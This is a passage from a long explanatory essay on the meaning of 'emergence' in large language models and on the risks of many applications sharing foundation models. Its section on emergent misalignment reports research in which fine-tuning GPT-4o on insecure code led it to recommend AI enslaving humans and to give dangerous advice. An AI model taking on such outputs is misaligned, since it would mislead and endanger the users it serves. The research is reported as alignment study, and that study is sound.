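Accuracy on addition stays below 12% over the first six model sizes, a more than fiftyfold increase, then passes 50% at the next doubling. Steinhardt's factor of 30 roughly matches the increase from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, which is about 26-fold. Accuracy on the word puzzle improves with each increase in size, without a sudden jump, although the same models did both tasks after the same training and Brown and colleagues required exact answers in both.

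Memorizing particular sums does not seem to explain the rise. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of them. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

The size at which addition appears also depends on the prompt. At 13 billion parameters, GPT-3 got 15% of the two-digit sums right with only an instruction, 73% with one solved example, and 56% with fifty. The biggest gain therefore came between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters when the prompt had no examples, and one model size earlier when it had a single example.

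### Abilities that come with longer training

Steinhardt adds that similar abilities can emerge when developers simply train for longer. He cites a 2021 version of *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues trained networks on small, algorithmically generated datasets.

A network trained on a table of sums with some cells left blank may soon memorize the filled cells but do no better than chance on the blank ones. A developer would normally stop training there, since the network already has the training answers right. Power and colleagues found that if training continues well past this point, a network can go from chance to perfect accuracy on examples it has never seen, a process they call *grokking*. Smaller datasets require more training before this happens.

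In grokking, the amount of training grows while the network and its data stay the same size. Steinhardt's definition covers this case because it does not specify which quantity has to vary. Grokking is also an interesting change that does not require an enormous model, so anyone with a modest computer can study it.

### The 2022 definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave "emergence" the meaning most researchers now associate with it. The paper appeared in June 2022, ten months after the Stanford report. Three of its sixteen authors, Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, had also worked on that report, and most of the others worked at Google.

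"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" starts with a general definition, adapted from a 2022 text by Steinhardt and traced back to Anderson: "Emergence is when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." It then narrows the definition for language models, counting an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it.

On its own, this is the scale-dependent meaning, and it would cover a gradual improvement. Wei and colleagues add that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and they also cite a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues for this. They then describe performance that stays near random up to a critical scale and then rises well above random, which is the abrupt meaning.

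The further claims do not follow from the definition. With 100 examples in the prompt, GPT-3's scores for removing stray punctuation from words were 0.1%, 0.3%, 2%, 4%, 7%, 11%, 27% and 67%, from the smallest model to the largest. The smallest model clearly lacked the ability. Someone who had seen the first seven scores might not have guessed 67%, but would certainly have expected a rise. Wei and colleagues' short definition fits this case, but their description of the curve does not fit very well.

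"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) plots published results, with each model as a point. The vertical axis shows performance on a task, and the horizontal axis shows training computation in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Plotting parameters instead would have given curves of similar shape, because developers had usually increased computation and parameters together. The paper does not plot the amount of training data, since many developers had trained all sizes of a model on the same number of examples.

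One of their examples combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's accuracy stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation and started to rise at 13 billion parameters. The accuracy of LaMDA, a Google model, started to rise at 68 billion. Another example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects such as history and law. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, and models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

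The strongest evidence for unpredictability comes from a test that GPT-3 failed in 2020, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggested that the cause might be GPT-3's design or its training to predict only the next word, and that a large model reading in both directions might do better. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change at 540 billion parameters, after a version with 62 billion had failed. The earlier explanation for the flat scores was therefore reasonable but probably wrong.

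Wei and colleagues write that better data could lower the scale at which an ability appears, and that they do not claim any ability requires a specific scale. They mention that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions at first seemed to help only very large models, but other researchers soon made it work in smaller models with a different design.

However, they can count an ability as emergent while accuracy is still low. They list 13 billion parameters as the scale at which three-digit addition and subtraction emerge in GPT-3, but according to Krakauer and colleagues, the version of that size got only 8% of three-digit additions right. The version with about 6 billion parameters got 1% and the one with 175 billion got 80%, so most of the improvement came above the scale they list.

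The narrower definition spread quickly. McKenzie counts more than 5,500 citations of the paper within four years, and Krakauer and colleagues observe that most of the roughly 100 papers in Berti and colleagues' survey equate emergence with abilities that appear discontinuously. The older meaning remained in use. Berti and colleagues also note that people call abilities emergent simply because they develop "implicitly" while a model learns to predict the next token, which is essentially the Stanford definition.

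### How a steady improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that the jumps usually come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

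P(all ten right) = p¹⁰

Now suppose that larger models have steadily higher values of p.

| Probability that each token is right | Average number of tokens right, out of 10 | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A model can appear to gain an ability suddenly because of how researchers score its outputs, even if nothing inside it changed suddenly. Counting correct tokens shows slow improvement from half right to almost entirely right, while accepting only perfect answers makes the same model seem unable to do the task until per-token accuracy p reaches about 0.8, after which it seems to learn quickly.

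Schaeffer and colleagues blame nonlinear scoring, such as the tenth power here, and discontinuous scoring, which turns a small difference into full credit or none. Multiple-choice tests are discontinuous because a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.24 may choose a wrong one at 0.26, and a slight improvement then changes its answer from wrong to right. If many questions are this close, many answers change at about the same model size.

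They tested the idea on addition. If a model answers 142 to the question "What is 98 plus 45?", it has two of the three digits right but scores zero for an exact match. According to Quanta Magazine, they found that models got more of the digits right as the number of parameters grew, so the ability to add seemed to improve gradually and predictably.

Some of the evidence predates the Stanford report. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) measured the loss on the correct answer to arithmetic problems in models of GPT-3's family and found that it improved smoothly with size, but the paper also describes "phases of learning". When researchers asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, tiny models gave the right names almost no weight. Larger models treated the question as one about a president but favoured George Washington both times, and only still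 larger ones answered both questions correctly. The change is smooth in one respect and a change in kind in another, which Steinhardt's definition allows but which is hard to describe under the definition that requires abruptness.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise small, compounding improvements. They measured the loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought exact matching was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the answer is not a long string. The loss also had not let them predict at what size a score would start to rise.

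Havlík points out that the dispute is partly about what it means to have mastered a task. For a shopkeeper, a total with two of three digits right is wrong, so exact matching can be the right measure of what people can use a model for, even when it misleads researchers about what changed inside the model.

A rough calculation on GPT-3's two-digit addition suggests that scoring whole answers instead of single digits explains some of the jump, but not all of it. If every answer had three digits and the model got each one right independently, its 11.9% score at 6.7 billion parameters would mean that it got 49% of digits right, and its 55.5% score at 13 billion would mean 82%. Accuracy per digit starts rising earlier, because the smallest model would already get 27% of digits right. But a gain from 49% to 82% in a single doubling of model size is still steep, and it would be steeper if answers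 had two digits. The assumption of independence is crude, so the calculation only shows that changing the score need not flatten a curve.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 study, tested the objection directly on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaces accuracy, which is all or nothing for each question, with two continuous measures. One is simply the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The other is the Brier score, which for one question adds up the squared errors over all the options:

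Brier score = Σ (y − ŷ)²

Here ŷ is the probability the model gives to an option, and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each of four options 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and one that gives the correct option 0.7 and the others 0.1 each scores 0.12.

All three measures improved suddenly once pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold. The researchers conclude that the threshold is real and suggest defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size, as those that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. This is attractive because scaling laws already predict the loss. But someone still has to find the threshold for each ability, and the simplest way is to train a model that has passed it.

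*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also describes abrupt changes, here in several continuous measures at once, including the length of the words a model produced and how its vocabulary developed. It takes the agreement between the measures as evidence that the model had reorganized. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for some genuine discontinuities, so the disagreement is narrower than the word "mirage" suggests and concerns how many of the reported jumps were genuine.

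### The element of chance

Scaling curves usually contain one model at each size, because training a large model several times is too expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this can be misleading. They trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random *seed*, a number that sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

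One task was addition with the digits written in reverse order. The networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, some networks did well on the longer numbers, others did badly, and few fell in between. The share that did well rose gradually with network size.

Suppose that successful networks score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises steadily, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 47.5%, 64.5% and 81.5%. A developer who trains one network at each size might get 5, 5, 5, 90 and 90, and report a breakthrough at the fourth size. Another might get 5, 90, 5, 90 and 90, and find the results confusing, even though the chances of success were the same for both. Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same data and settings, some seeds give sharp jumps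 and others nearly straight lines.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. They therefore disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues and hold that a network either learns the method or fails to. They also disagree with Wei and colleagues, holding that the size at which one network first succeeds is not the size that the ability requires. The minimum for Zhao and colleagues' addition networks was three layers or two attention heads per layer, but most seeds succeeded only at sizes well above it.

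They could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took two models of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset some of the last parts to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. Some scored near zero because they had not learned the required answer format, and the rest scored 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. At 5% almost every run failed, and above 20% none did. The larger model succeeded consistently at 10%. Because this method only approximates separate training runs, it is decent evidence that chance matters in language models but weak evidence of how much it matters in the largest ones.

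Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one test, the model had to recognize that a sequence was repeating and supply the next number.

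The probability that a model gave to the right number stayed very small, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at different points for different seeds, and some small models never showed it. Larger models showed it earlier on average, and all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Exact matching cannot have created the jump, because the measure was a probability. But each test used a single example, which makes a jump easier to see than in an average over many questions.

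Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely cause. A language model has many components, called *attention heads*, that determine how much attention each earlier token gets. At the moment of the jump, several heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model as it was just before, most of the ability appeared. This is much stronger evidence than a curve, because they changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed as a result.

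Their explanation covers a few simple skills in fairly small models. Berti and colleagues count 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue and write that nobody has yet checked most of them for an internal mechanism. Some may well be effects of scoring, others may reflect a lucky random seed, and some may be sudden in the way Baherwani and colleagues observed.

### Induced without abrupt, and abrupt without induced

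"Induced" describes where a behaviour came from, while "abrupt" describes how its strength changes as something else increases, and a behaviour can have either property without the other. GPT-3's ability to solve a word puzzle, for example, was induced but gradual. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a procedure for turning "lyinevitab" into "inevitably", and the score rose with each increase in model size, from 4.6% to 37.9%.

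A program that sorts a list of customers can show the reverse. A programmer has written every step, and the program loads the whole list into memory before sorting it. If the list takes up four gigabytes, the program fails on a computer with one, two or three gigabytes of free memory and works perfectly on one with five. Plotted against memory, its success rate stays at zero and then jumps to 100%. Although the program is not a language model, it fits Wei and colleagues' picture of a threshold very well, yet none of its behaviour is induced.

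| | Improves gradually | Jumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Training produced it** | GPT-3 restoring words with cycled letters | GPT-3 adding two-digit numbers, if exact answers count |
| **A programmer wrote it** | A chess program that looks further ahead on faster computers | The sorting program when memory runs short |

Calling an ability induced also requires different evidence from calling it abrupt, so a researcher can know that an ability was induced without knowing whether it appeared abruptly. To find out whether GPT-3's addition is induced, she needs to know only whether anyone at OpenAI wrote an addition procedure into that one model. To find out whether it is abrupt, she has to test models of several sizes, choose a way of scoring them and, given Zhao and colleagues' results, preferably train each size more than once.

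Two properties can occur together more often than chance would suggest even if neither implies the other. Steinhardt thinks that qualitative change is most common in self-organizing systems, which include machine learning. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest one reason. A network that has to find its own method may or may not find it, so a small change in the odds changes what a developer sees. The sorting program has no random seed, so its outcome doesn't vary in this way. Training may therefore make some kinds of jump more likely without making every trained ability appear suddenly.

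### What the criticism means for the 2021 definition

Schaeffer and colleagues criticized the claim that abilities appear sharply and unpredictably. The Stanford definition does not require this. GPT-3 acquired its method for doing sums through training, however a researcher scores the answers. Even if every curve in Wei and colleagues' paper were smooth, the models' behaviour would still be "implicitly induced". Readers can easily miss that the 2021 report and the 2022 paper use "emergent" differently, because Bommasani and Liang led the writing of the first and co-wrote the second. Wei and colleagues do say that people use the word informally and in many ways, and that theirs is a focused definition.

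The criticism also leaves most of the scale-dependent meaning intact. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right is useless for the task, whether or not accuracy rises smoothly from there to 90%. But the criticism weakens the argument that academics need large models "to even ask the right questions". If counting correct digits or measuring the loss reveals the beginnings of an ability in a small model, researchers can study some questions about that ability without a large one. In the ten-token example, a researcher with only small models would miss a clear trend if she counted only perfect answers.

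Its effect on predictability is more limited than it first appears. An article by Stanford HAI suggested that the paper might end a worry about "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". A smooth measure does help a developer forecast an ability, but only if she has already thought of the ability, has a test for it, and knows how the measure relates to the performance that people care about. Wei and colleagues had the loss on their six tasks and still could not predict when the scores would rise. Changing the score also does not address the "black-box" part of the worry, which arises because nobody wrote the model's methods and few people can read them.

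## The risk argument from undesigned behaviour to shared hidden flaws

The worry about black-box models is half of an argument in section 1.1 of the Stanford report. The other half is that many products rely on the same model. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "aggressive homogenization through these models is risky business". Their argument has five steps:

1. Foundation models get their abilities from training. No designer constructed those abilities.
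2. For that reason, people find the models hard to understand, and the models fail in unexpected ways.
3. Many applications use the same few models.
4. An application built on a model inherits the model's flaws.
5. Therefore, building so many applications on these models is risky.

In this argument, "emergent" has the meaning the report defines, which is induced by training. The argument would hold equally well if the abilities had appeared gradually and the developers had expected all of them, because only the failures have to be unexpected.

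Few people would dispute that the abilities come from training, but an application usually contains more than the model. For example, Google Search used BERT as one of its signals, so people still designed much of the rest of the system.

### Learned but readable

A system can learn its behaviour from data and still be easy to understand, like the spam filter with its readable weights. People can then find its flaws by reading it. Suppose a bank fits a simple formula to its records of past loans and gets

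score = 1 + 0.03 × income in thousands of pounds − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.5 × (1 if the applicant moved house in the past year)

Nobody at the bank chose these weights, but anyone can see that a recent house move counts against an applicant as much as earning about £17,000 less. If the bank thinks this is unfair, it can remove the flaw before lending any money.

Hand-written software can also be hard to understand. A payroll program that dozens of people have patched over thirty years may contain special cases that nobody at the company can explain, even though people wrote all of them.

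Whether people can interpret a system therefore depends mostly on its size and form. The argument also requires the premise that nobody can yet interpret the methods that training produces in networks as large as GPT-3. Kathleen Creel and eight co-authors supply this premise in section 5.6 of the report by Bommasani and colleagues. They write that the "current uninterpretability" of foundation models, along with training that aims at no particular task, makes the models' weaknesses hard to predict, understand and fix.

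Training makes opacity more likely. Programmers had a reason for each line of a payroll program, and may have written it down or still remember it, but nobody had a reason for a particular parameter of GPT-3. The uninterpretability of foundation models may be temporary, however. If researchers learned to read these networks well enough, much of the argument for caution would lose its force, even though the models would be just as emergent, because they would still be products of training.

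Models can also fail unexpectedly for reasons other than opacity. Image networks trained on ImageNet often rely on shortcuts, such as using green grass in the background to recognize cows. This shortcut fails when the cow is on a beach. An interpretable model could learn the same shortcut, but its developers would be more likely to notice it.

### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports an unexpected failure in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and receives code with a security hole, without any warning. They then asked it eight selected questions unrelated to programming, and about 20% of its answers were what the researchers call misaligned. Some recommended that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers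 to these questions. The fine-tuned model gave a much lower share of misaligned answers on a broader set of questions.

Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code mostly did not change either when the user in each example had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The training seems to have taught the model something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user such code.

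"Emergent" in "emergent misalignment" means that the training examples didn't aim at the behaviour and that the researchers did not expect it. The behaviour is also induced, so it fits the Stanford definition. It does not require a large model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. They produced the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and larger models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

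In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the network and found a pattern of activity, associated with toxic characters in text, that was stronger in the misaligned models. Artificially strengthening this pattern made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored normal behaviour. Interpretability helped only partly here, because the researchers could trace and reduce the flaw only after somebody had noticed it.

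These results support the claim that trained models fail unexpectedly, but they complicate the claim about inheritance. GPT-4o did not give these answers before fine-tuning, so the misaligned version did not simply inherit a flaw that the original already displayed. If OpenAI's explanation is right, that version inherited a pattern from pretraining that fine-tuning then strengthened. Two companies could therefore adapt the same model differently and find that only one of their products misbehaves, and they could not have predicted which one by testing the original model.

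### Shared flaws in hand-written code

Reuse and inheritance cause trouble in ordinary software too. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events, such as a failed login. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed that it treated certain text in those records as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. By typing such text into a login box, an attacker could make a company's server download and run the attacker's program. The flaw dated from 2013, and officials at the US cybersecurity agency estimated that it affected hundreds of millions of devices.

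People wrote every line of Log4j, and the code was public, so a shared hidden flaw requires neither training nor an unreadable system. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge much the same point in section 5.6, where they compare a foundation model to a faulty part used in many cars or airplanes and say the concern applies to any widely adopted standard technology.

Opacity matters more after someone finds the flaw. Programmers could identify the feature of Log4j that caused the problem and switch it off, and a company could check whether it used an affected version. The first repair was incomplete, but programmers could see why. A flawed foundation model usually has no single line to delete. The developer can train the model further, but cannot be sure that this has removed the flaw rather than made it rarer. Companies that adapted an earlier copy still have the old parameters.

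The argument also has to account for an advantage of reuse. According to the authors' October 2021 reply, published by Stanford HAI, concentrating on a few models lets people pool their work on making those models more robust and less biased, which can benefit every application. An organisation with no security staff may well be safer with a widely used component than with one it wrote itself. The benefit is smaller when developers cannot tell what is wrong or confirm that they have fixed it.

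### The arithmetic of failing together

"Homogenization" has two meanings in the Stanford report, just as "emergence" has several. In a commentary that Stanford CRFM published in October 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio point out that section 1 uses "homogenization" for models and methods becoming the same, while section 5 uses it for outcomes becoming the same. Experiments are needed to find out whether using the same model leads to the same outcomes.

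Suppose three companies each use a system that wrongly rejects 5% of people. If the errors are independent, all three systems wrongly reject the same person with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 125 people in a million. If one shared flaw causes all the errors, the systems all reject the same 5%, or 50,000 people in a million. Real systems would probably fall in between, so the table also includes a case in which a shared flaw causes two of the five percentage points and the remaining errors are independent.

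| Source of the errors | Rejected by all three | Rejected by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Partly a shared flaw | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Entirely a shared flaw | 5% | 5% |

Each system has the same error rate in every row, so testing the systems one at a time would not reveal the difference between rows. Even the partly shared flaw makes rejection by all three about 160 times as common as it would be by chance.

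Sharing also reduces the proportion of people who meet any error, from 14.3% to 5%. Which column matters depends on the situation. Someone looking for a loan needs only one lender to say yes, so she is worse off if the lenders share a flaw. Someone whose address is stored with three companies is harmed if any of them leaks it, so she is better off if they all have the same weakness.

### Experiments on shared components

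Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this into a measurement. They call it a *systemic failure* when a person gets a bad outcome from every system she deals with, and they divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently:

H = observed rate of failure by all systems ÷ (failure rate of system 1 × … × failure rate of system k)

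H is 1 if there is no more overlap than chance would produce. In the three rows of the table above, it is 1, about 160, and 400. Dividing this way lets researchers compare systems with different error rates. But a rare event can have an H of 400, so the observed rate matters too.

The researchers expected systems that shared components to fail the same people more often. On three fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably had this effect, generally more for individuals than for racial groups. But sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which surprised them. With both CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, the outcome depended heavily on how they adapted the model. *Linear probing*, which keeps the pretrained parameters fixed and trains only a simple classifier on the model's output, consistently produced more overlap in failures than fine-tuning.

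A likely explanation is that fine-tuning changes the shared part, so adapted versions become less alike. The report's claim that adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw is therefore too strong. Creel, who also worked on this experiment, and her co-authors had already allowed in section 5.6 that developers might remove a flaw during adaptation. The first direct test of the argument's most important claim thus gave that claim only partial support.

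Later work found that language models trained by different companies make many of the same mistakes. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 ten-option questions, out of more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one should have attracted about 23% of them. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did.

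The same wrong answer from several systems is better evidence of a shared flaw than failure alone, because unrelated systems will also fail difficult questions. It is still not conclusive, since a well-made test includes wrong answers that tempt people too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another, and found substantial agreement between models when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, apparently because one is based on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. If that continues, failures will become less common as models become more accurate, but trying another model will be less likely to avoid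 them.

Using several models at once may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Part of that gap could arise because weaker models' votes counted as much as the best model's. All 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6% of the questions, so a lawyer who asked all of them would nearly always get the right answer from at least one, but would not know which answer was right.

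None of these measurements shows that a shared foundation model caused the errors. Most of the models come from different developers, who probably trained them on much of the same public text, so the overlap in errors fits the 2022 finding about shared data. A customer who switches to another company therefore cannot be sure of getting an independent opinion.

### When a better algorithm gives worse results

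Hiring is the most closely studied example. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which section 5.6 of the Stanford report cites, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than what it replaces and nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Each firm hires its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

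Suppose there are three applicants, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The firms' own evaluators put the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The figures below use the Mallows model of noisy rankings, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order.

| This firm uses | The other firm uses | Average value of this firm's hire |
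|---|---|---|
| Own evaluator | Own evaluator | 6.21 |
| Algorithm | Own evaluator | 6.38 |
| Own evaluator | Algorithm | 6.14 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each ends up with 6.18, compared with 6.21 if neither does, because the second firm to hire has to take the next name on the same ranking, which may be wrong. If the algorithm ranks the best applicant last, neither firm will hire her, whereas a separate evaluator might have noticed her.

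Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions on ranking errors, some algorithm has this effect no matter how accurate the firms' own evaluators are. The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but it does not settle the question for other models.

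The proof holds regardless of where the algorithm came from. A formula that people designed by hand would produce the same result if both firms used it, so homogenization can cause harm without emergence.

Raghavan has since questioned another common worry, that shared algorithms shut people out. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. For example, if two firms each hire one of three candidates and every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate misses out in 2 of 6 possible cases with a shared ranking and 12 of 36 with separate rankings, which is a one in three chance either way.

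This is a good objection to applying the table of three systems directly to hiring, because a company that wrongly rejects one person usually hires another. It is weaker where people don't compete for good outcomes. If three hospitals use software that misses the same tumour, no other patient gains a correct diagnosis. Even in hiring, the count covers only one round, and a shared algorithm could put the same people last in round after round. Hedden and Raghavan find more merit in the objection that a single algorithm discards useful information, though they note that a company could in principle combine many algorithms into one.

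### A hiring vendor with 156 clients

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, tested these ideas on real decisions, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with short online games. The data covered about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The models recommended rejecting about 42% of applications, and a recruiter would rarely look at those.

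The models rejected 10% of the people who applied to four positions for all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten for all ten. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, these figures would have been roughly 3% and less than 0.02%. In a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers found that, for every number of applications, rejection by every position was significantly more common than chance would produce.

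Bommasani and his co-authors made the same comparison with an earlier study, in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Applicants were rejected by all firms as often as would be expected if the firms had decided independently. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the firms were filling entry-level jobs and Bommasani and his co-authors had to count similar résumés with different home addresses as the same applicant. Those résumés also lacked many of the lasting differences between real people.

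The overlap at pymetrics may not come from a flaw. The company kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for other applications, so a person who did badly carried the same results from one employer to the next. Some of these people may have been poor candidates for every job they applied for. The study did not measure whether the games predicted job performance.

The researchers then calculated the outcome that 939 of the applicants would have received from each of 495 models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52. But if people applied only to jobs similar to those that applicants like them had chosen, they would need about 25 applications under the shared system to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

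The study also found a flaw that was not visible in the vendor's overall figures. Under US guidelines, a position can attract scrutiny if it selects one racial group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. No group fell below the four-fifths level when all positions were combined. When positions were examined individually, 10.6% fell below it for Black applicants, and about 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers do not yet know why.

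Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, goes further and says these tools "increase racial bias". The study does not show an increase, because it did not compare the models with what the same employers would have done without them.

This is the best evidence so far that reliance on one supplier can concentrate rejections, but it is not evidence about foundation models. Pymetrics trained small models for its clients, using the same method and most of the same games. In 42 cases, more than one company used the same model. Some of the risks would exist without a learned model. Fortune (2026) reports the researchers' warning that an outage at a dominant vendor could disrupt hiring at thousands of employers at once.

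### What the sceptics of 2021 thought was wrong

Three of the commentaries that the Stanford group published in October 2021 dispute the report's enthusiasm for reasons mostly unrelated to emergence.

In *Has AI found a new Foundation*, Marcus and Davis considered unreliability the main problem with large pretrained models. They gave GPT-3 the start of a story in which a thirsty person accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Marcus and Davis thought "foundation" was a misleading name because they saw nothing in these models comparable to the reliability of an operating system, which stores files almost perfectly and so lets programmers build a word processor on top of it. They proposed giving AI explicit models of the world,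 reasoning and common sense.

Their case does not involve emergence. A model that is unreliable in these ways would be a poor foundation whether a programmer or a learning algorithm had produced its behaviour. Their examples are also quite different from hidden flaws, since a few minutes of testing revealed them. Some of their evidence is out of date. For example, they claimed that these models have no natural way to use databases, but developers now routinely connect the two. Such improvements would not weaken the argument from hidden flaws, which becomes more relevant as models get reliable enough for people to stop checking them.

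In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik calls language models "castles in the air", though useful ones, because they learn from text without perceiving or acting on the physical world. He quotes a statement of a view common in cognitive science, that intelligence emerges as an agent interacts with its environment. He uses this idea of emergence to explain what language models are missing, not why they are hard to predict.

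Malik accepts that the models inherit biases from internet text but doesn't dwell on it. His second complaint, which is closer to homogenization, is that AI researchers tend to over-invest in whatever approach is currently popular. He thinks universities should pursue many different ones. If the popular approach has a basic limitation, everyone working on it will share that limitation, but the flaw will be in a research programme and not in a model. In a reply to his first complaint, published by Stanford HAI, Bommasani and Liang noted that some foundation models already learned from images and video as well as text. The complaint about over-investment would apply to those models too.

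Blodgett and Madaio wrote about education, where the Stanford report expressed hope that foundation models would help teach many more students. Their main concern was that a few developers would decide what and how students learn, and that teachers, students and the public would lose their say. They objected to using answers from Stack Overflow to train a system that gives students feedback, because the programming forum can be hostile to beginners and women. They also expected automated feedback on essays to favour the dominant variety of English, which would pressure students who speak other varieties to give up their own.

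Blodgett and Madaio's argument relies entirely on reuse and inheritance. They say it applies even if the models work as described, so it doesn't depend on unexpected failures. An interpretable model wouldn't satisfy them either, because a teacher could understand exactly why a system marked down her student's essay and still have had no part in deciding what counts as good writing.

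## The risk argument from unpredicted capabilities to early preparation

Blodgett and Madaio's objection would hold even if a model did exactly what its developers expected. Several other arguments from 2021 and early 2022 start from the premise that developers don't know what their current or next models can do. Their conclusion is that people should prepare for dangerous abilities before anyone has observed them.

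### Tests for abilities nobody has named

An evaluator can only test for an ability she has thought of. In section 4.4 of the Stanford report, Bommasani, Ethayarajh and Khattab build an argument on this:

1. To understand a model through tests, people have to decide beforehand what to test for.
2. Foundation models acquire skills, such as in-context learning, that are hard to anticipate.
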